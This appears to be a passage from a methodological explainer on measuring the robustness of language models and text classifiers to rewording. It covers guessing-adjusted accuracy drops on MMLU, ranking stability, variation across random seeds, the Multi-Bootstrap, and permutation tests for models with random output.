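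The choice of measure can change which model looks more robust. On multiple-choice science questions, the diffusion model Dream lost 16.6 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen2.5 lost 18.0, so Dream looks more robust. But Dream lost 20.4% of its original accuracy and Qwen2.5 lost 20.0%. Yadav and colleagues found no significant difference between these relative drops (p = 0.66).

Multiple-choice questions and classifiers need a further adjustment for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the texts and guesses the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. Its accuracy is

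A = k + g × (1 − k)

If rewording turns a share f of the known answers into guesses, accuracy falls by f × k × (1 − g), which equals f × (A − g). So

f = drop / (A − g)

In words, dividing the drop by the accuracy above the guessing level estimates the share of known answers lost.

The Amazon reviews have two equally common labels, so g is 50%. With three changed words, f is 10.7% for DistilBERT, 11.0% for the CNN and 10.7% for the LSTM, and the reversal disappears. But DistilBERT's errors increased the most, by 66%, from 7.0% to 11.6% of reviews, compared with 44% for the CNN and 39% for the LSTM. A user who has to correct every mistake by hand may care more about the increase in errors than about f.

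### Model size on MMLU and SQuAD

Kostić and colleagues correlated the drop from synonym rewrites with the logarithm of model size. On MMLU the correlation was 0.84, so larger models lost more points. It was −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA, where larger models lost less. The correlations for syntax rewrites had the same signs on MMLU (0.72) and SQuAD (−0.79). Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task and that larger models can be more fragile.

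MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy, and a small model that already scores near that level can't drop much further. The last column of this table is recalculated from the published scores using the formula for f with a guessing level of 25%.

| Model | Original accuracy | Synonym drop (points) | Share of accuracy above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
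| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |
| gemma-3-4b | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| gemma-3-12b | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| gemma-3-27b | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

The share lost falls with size for Llama and Qwen3 and barely changes for Gemma. Across the 15 open models that scored above 30%, size correlates at about 0.7 with the drop in points and about −0.7 with the adjusted drop. (Sizes come from the models' names, except for Mistral-Large, which is counted as 123 billion parameters.) So the published scores don't show that larger models are more fragile on MMLU.

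Adjusting for guessing also removes much of the difference between these results and those on SQuAD, where a model can gain little by guessing. On SQuAD, Llama-3.2-1B lost 5.7% of its original word-overlap F1 score and Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.8%. With the adjustment, larger models in this family lose a smaller share of their score on both benchmarks.

The recalculation assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among four options, but a model can often rule out one or two of them. It also gives meaningless results when accuracy is near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% and lost 0.9 points, which the formula converts to an impossible loss of 129%. The smallest Gemma model scored 13.3%, perhaps because many of its answers were in the wrong format.

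If a quarter of the answers flipped, the margin of sampling error would be about ±2.4 percentage points on Llama-3.2-3B's 21% and ±1.4 on Llama-3.3-70B's 17%. The adjustment also can't show whether rewriting made some questions unanswerable or whether a model had memorized the originals. Larger models in a family may also have been trained differently, so size isn't necessarily the cause of differences in their results.

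### Whether rewording changes the ranking

A large drop doesn't change the ranking of models if they all lose about the same amount. Kostić and colleagues measured the stability of their rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Their 23 models form 253 pairs. The table includes a rough number of swapped pairs, calculated from τ assuming no models tie.

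| Benchmark | Rewrite | Kendall's τ | Lower end of 95% interval | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2 or 3 |
| MMLU | Syntax | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 |
| SQuAD | Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.83 | 9 |
| SQuAD | Syntax | 0.87 | 0.75 | 16 |
| AMEGA | Synonyms | 0.89 | 0.80 | 14 |
| AMEGA | Syntax | 0.87 | 0.75 | 16 |

MMLU had the largest average drop, 7.7 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite a similar result from Lunardi and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing often lowered scores but left rankings stable.

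Kostić and colleagues describe leaderboards on the more complex tasks as brittle. GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th place on SQuAD after the syntax rewrites. But their SQuAD and AMEGA test sets are far smaller than MMLU, and several models have nearly equal scores. Six models have an original SQuAD F1 between 88.9 and 90.1, so a new sample of 1,000 questions could reorder them without any rewording. Comparing rankings on two random halves of the original questions would show how many rank changes to expect from small samples alone.

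### Whether accurate models are automatically robust

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness mostly follows from how well a model performs a task. They measured robustness as the share of examples for which a model gave the same answer under all 24 combinations of prompt settings. Across their models and data sets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. They suggest that researchers may need to spend less effort measuring robustness separately, since it should improve as models master a task.

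Part of the relationship between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time has fewer opportunities to give inconsistent answers than one that is right 45% of the time. Each model is therefore compared with a random baseline that has the same accuracy but makes its errors independently under each setting. On the IMDB film reviews, this baseline would be consistent on 33 to 54% of examples, whereas the real models were consistent on 81 to 94%.

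The baseline is easy to beat because, like the scattered model described earlier, it spreads its errors over all texts, while real errors tend to concentrate on difficult ones. Beating the baseline shows that errors are concentrated on difficult texts here too, but it doesn't show how a model would handle new wordings of those texts.

Most of the variation in accuracy comes from the difference between easy and hard data sets, whose averages range from 45% to 97%, so accuracy is much less informative for someone choosing between models for one task. On IMDB, the models' accuracies are within 2 points of each other, but their consistency differs by up to 13 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of examples and gpt-oss-20b on 56%, although their accuracy differed by only 1 point. With 100 examples per data set, that 22-point gap has a margin of error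 of about ±13 points if the two models' results are independent, so it is probably real.

A bad model can also score well on measures of consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support their argument with results from ToRR, the benchmark of questions about tables. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest performance of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 63%. It failed nearly every time, so its scores hardly varied. Measuring the drop in accuracy would have the same problem, since a model that scores 4% can lose at most 4 percentage points.

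The broad pattern still agrees with the recalculated MMLU results, where more accurate models generally lose a smaller share of their accuracy above chance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their claim to light prompt changes and exclude strong adversarial attacks.

### One trained model or a training method

An accuracy drop is measured on one trained model, so comparing one model of each type can't support a general claim such as "transformers are more robust than CNNs." Yadav and colleagues compared the diffusion model LLaDA with LLaMA-3, and another diffusion model, Dream, with Qwen2.5. LLaDA had a smaller relative drop than LLaMA-3 under 88 to 91% of the noise conditions, and the difference was significant on all three tasks. This pair alone would have made diffusion models look more robust, but Dream showed no significant advantage over Qwen2.5 on two of the tasks and did significantly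 worse on the third.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on each model's weights and training data. Their results contradict the claim that every diffusion model is more robust, but can't show that training data is the cause, because the models in each pair differ in many aspects of their training.

Two models trained the same way can still differ, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that was trained five times with different seeds. On 53,738 test texts, its balanced accuracy averaged 92.20%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The paper calls this variation low, but it is three-quarters the size of DistilBERT's one-word drop of 1.0 point.

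Other classifiers vary far more between random seeds. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports results for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained with ten seeds. Accuracy on one data set averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points, while the standard deviation on another was 2.2 points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 (a standard deviation of about 4.3 points) over five seeds on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another.

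These figures are for accuracy, and the drop may vary less or more. A seed that produces a weak model will often lower accuracy on the original and reworded texts alike, and this part cancels in the subtraction. If both accuracies have a standard deviation σ across seeds and a correlation r, the drop has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

With σ = 0.75 points, this is 0.34 points if r is 0.9 and 1.06 points if r is zero.

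Stable accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable drop. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds and used them in systems that decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was 62.6 ± 1.2%, but a measure of gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. (The measure is the correlation between the system's gender associations for occupations and employment statistics.)

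*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a similar contrast for certified robustness, which requires a proof that small changes to an input can't alter the prediction. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8%, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst models. The paper compares this with an earlier study of image classifiers, in which accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1% across 50 seeds. Neither result shows how much the accuracy drop from word-level changes will vary between seeds, so the tester has to measure it.

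Adding test texts can't reduce the variation between seeds. Suppose the drop has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, and a tester trains five models with each of two methods. Even with unlimited test texts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two methods' average drops is about ±0.7 points. With one model per method, as in the Wells Fargo results, a tester can't estimate this margin from the data.

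Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both seeds and test texts. For two training methods, it works as follows.

1. Train several models with each method and record every model's flip score on every text.
2. Draw seeds at random with replacement, and separately draw test texts with replacement.
3. Calculate each method's average drop over the drawn seeds and texts, then subtract one from the other.
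4. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the differences shows the combined uncertainty.

Both methods use the same drawn texts. They also use the same drawn seeds if each seed gives a matched pair of models, such as the same pretrained BERT with and without an extra training step. A CNN and a transformer have no matching seeds, so the program draws the seeds for each separately.

Leaving out the uncertainty from either the seeds or the test examples can change the conclusion. Sellam and colleagues compared two training methods for reducing gender bias. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005 for the difference, and resampling only the test examples gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132.

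Showing that a training method or architecture improves robustness requires testing models trained with several random seeds. One model is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a finished classifier is safe to deploy, because models trained with other seeds will never be used. It is also enough for someone who tests a commercial language model and makes claims only about that version.

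### Models with random output

When a language model's output is partly random, a tester has to separate the effect of rewording from the ordinary variation between runs. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) proposed a test for this that works on free text and doesn't need correct answers.

1. The tester collects k answers to the original input and k answers to the changed one.
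2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that a program can calculate how similar any two answers are.
3. The program collects the similarities between pairs of answers to the original input, which show the ordinary variation. It also collects the similarities between original and changed answers.
4. It calculates the distance between these two sets of similarities. A large distance suggests that the change shifted the answers.
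5. To get a p-value, it pools all 2k answers, splits them at random into two groups of k and recalculates the distance. It repeats this many times and counts how often the random distance is at least as large as the real one.

Under the null hypothesis, the change has no effect on the distribution of answers, so the labels "original" and "changed" are arbitrary and a random split should give similar distances. The program has to shuffle whole answers, not similarity scores, because each answer appears in many pairs, which makes its scores correlated. With k = 3 answers in each group, there are only 20 possible splits, so a p-value based on all of them can't fall below 0.05.

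Rauba and colleagues applied the test to nine models, telling each to answer a medical question in various roles. They expected medical roles such as "doctor" to leave the answers alone and roles such as "comedian" to change them. None of the four medical roles caused a significant shift in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of the four other roles, two caused a significant shift in GPT-4 and three did in GPT-3.5. The smaller models' results didn't follow this pattern, so Rauba and colleagues conclude that those models are less robust.

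The results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, contradict that conclusion. It had no significant shift for any medical role but had significant shifts for three of the other four roles. This fits the expected pattern as well as GPT-3.5's results do and better than GPT-4's. Phi-3-mini had no significant shifts, perhaps because its answers varied too much between runs for the test to detect any. Counting each model's significant results is again a shortcut that compares p-values instead of effects.

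The distances are hard to compare as well. When the shift was not significant, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, so a distance of 0.2 may reflect only random variation. Rauba and colleagues also found that the results are sensitive to the choice of embedding model.

With a fixed list of labels, the tester can apply the same idea without embeddings. Suppose a model labels a text correctly in 18 of 20 runs on the original and 12 of 20 runs on a variant. Shuffling the 40 results gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.065, so even this large difference isn't quite significant for a single text. To test a whole test set, the tester can shuffle the results within each text, square the difference in the share of correct answers between original and variant, and add up the squares across texts. This can detect rewording that helps on some texts and hurts on others, which an average drop would miss.

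Random output also inflates the flip rate. If a model labels a text correctly with probability p, two runs on the same text disagree about correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose p is 0.5 for 100 of 1,000 texts and the labels of the other 900 never change. Two runs on the unchanged texts then give a flip rate of about 5%, while a model with steady output would have a flip rate of zero. Two models' flip rates after rewording can therefore be compared only alongside their flip rates on unchanged texts.
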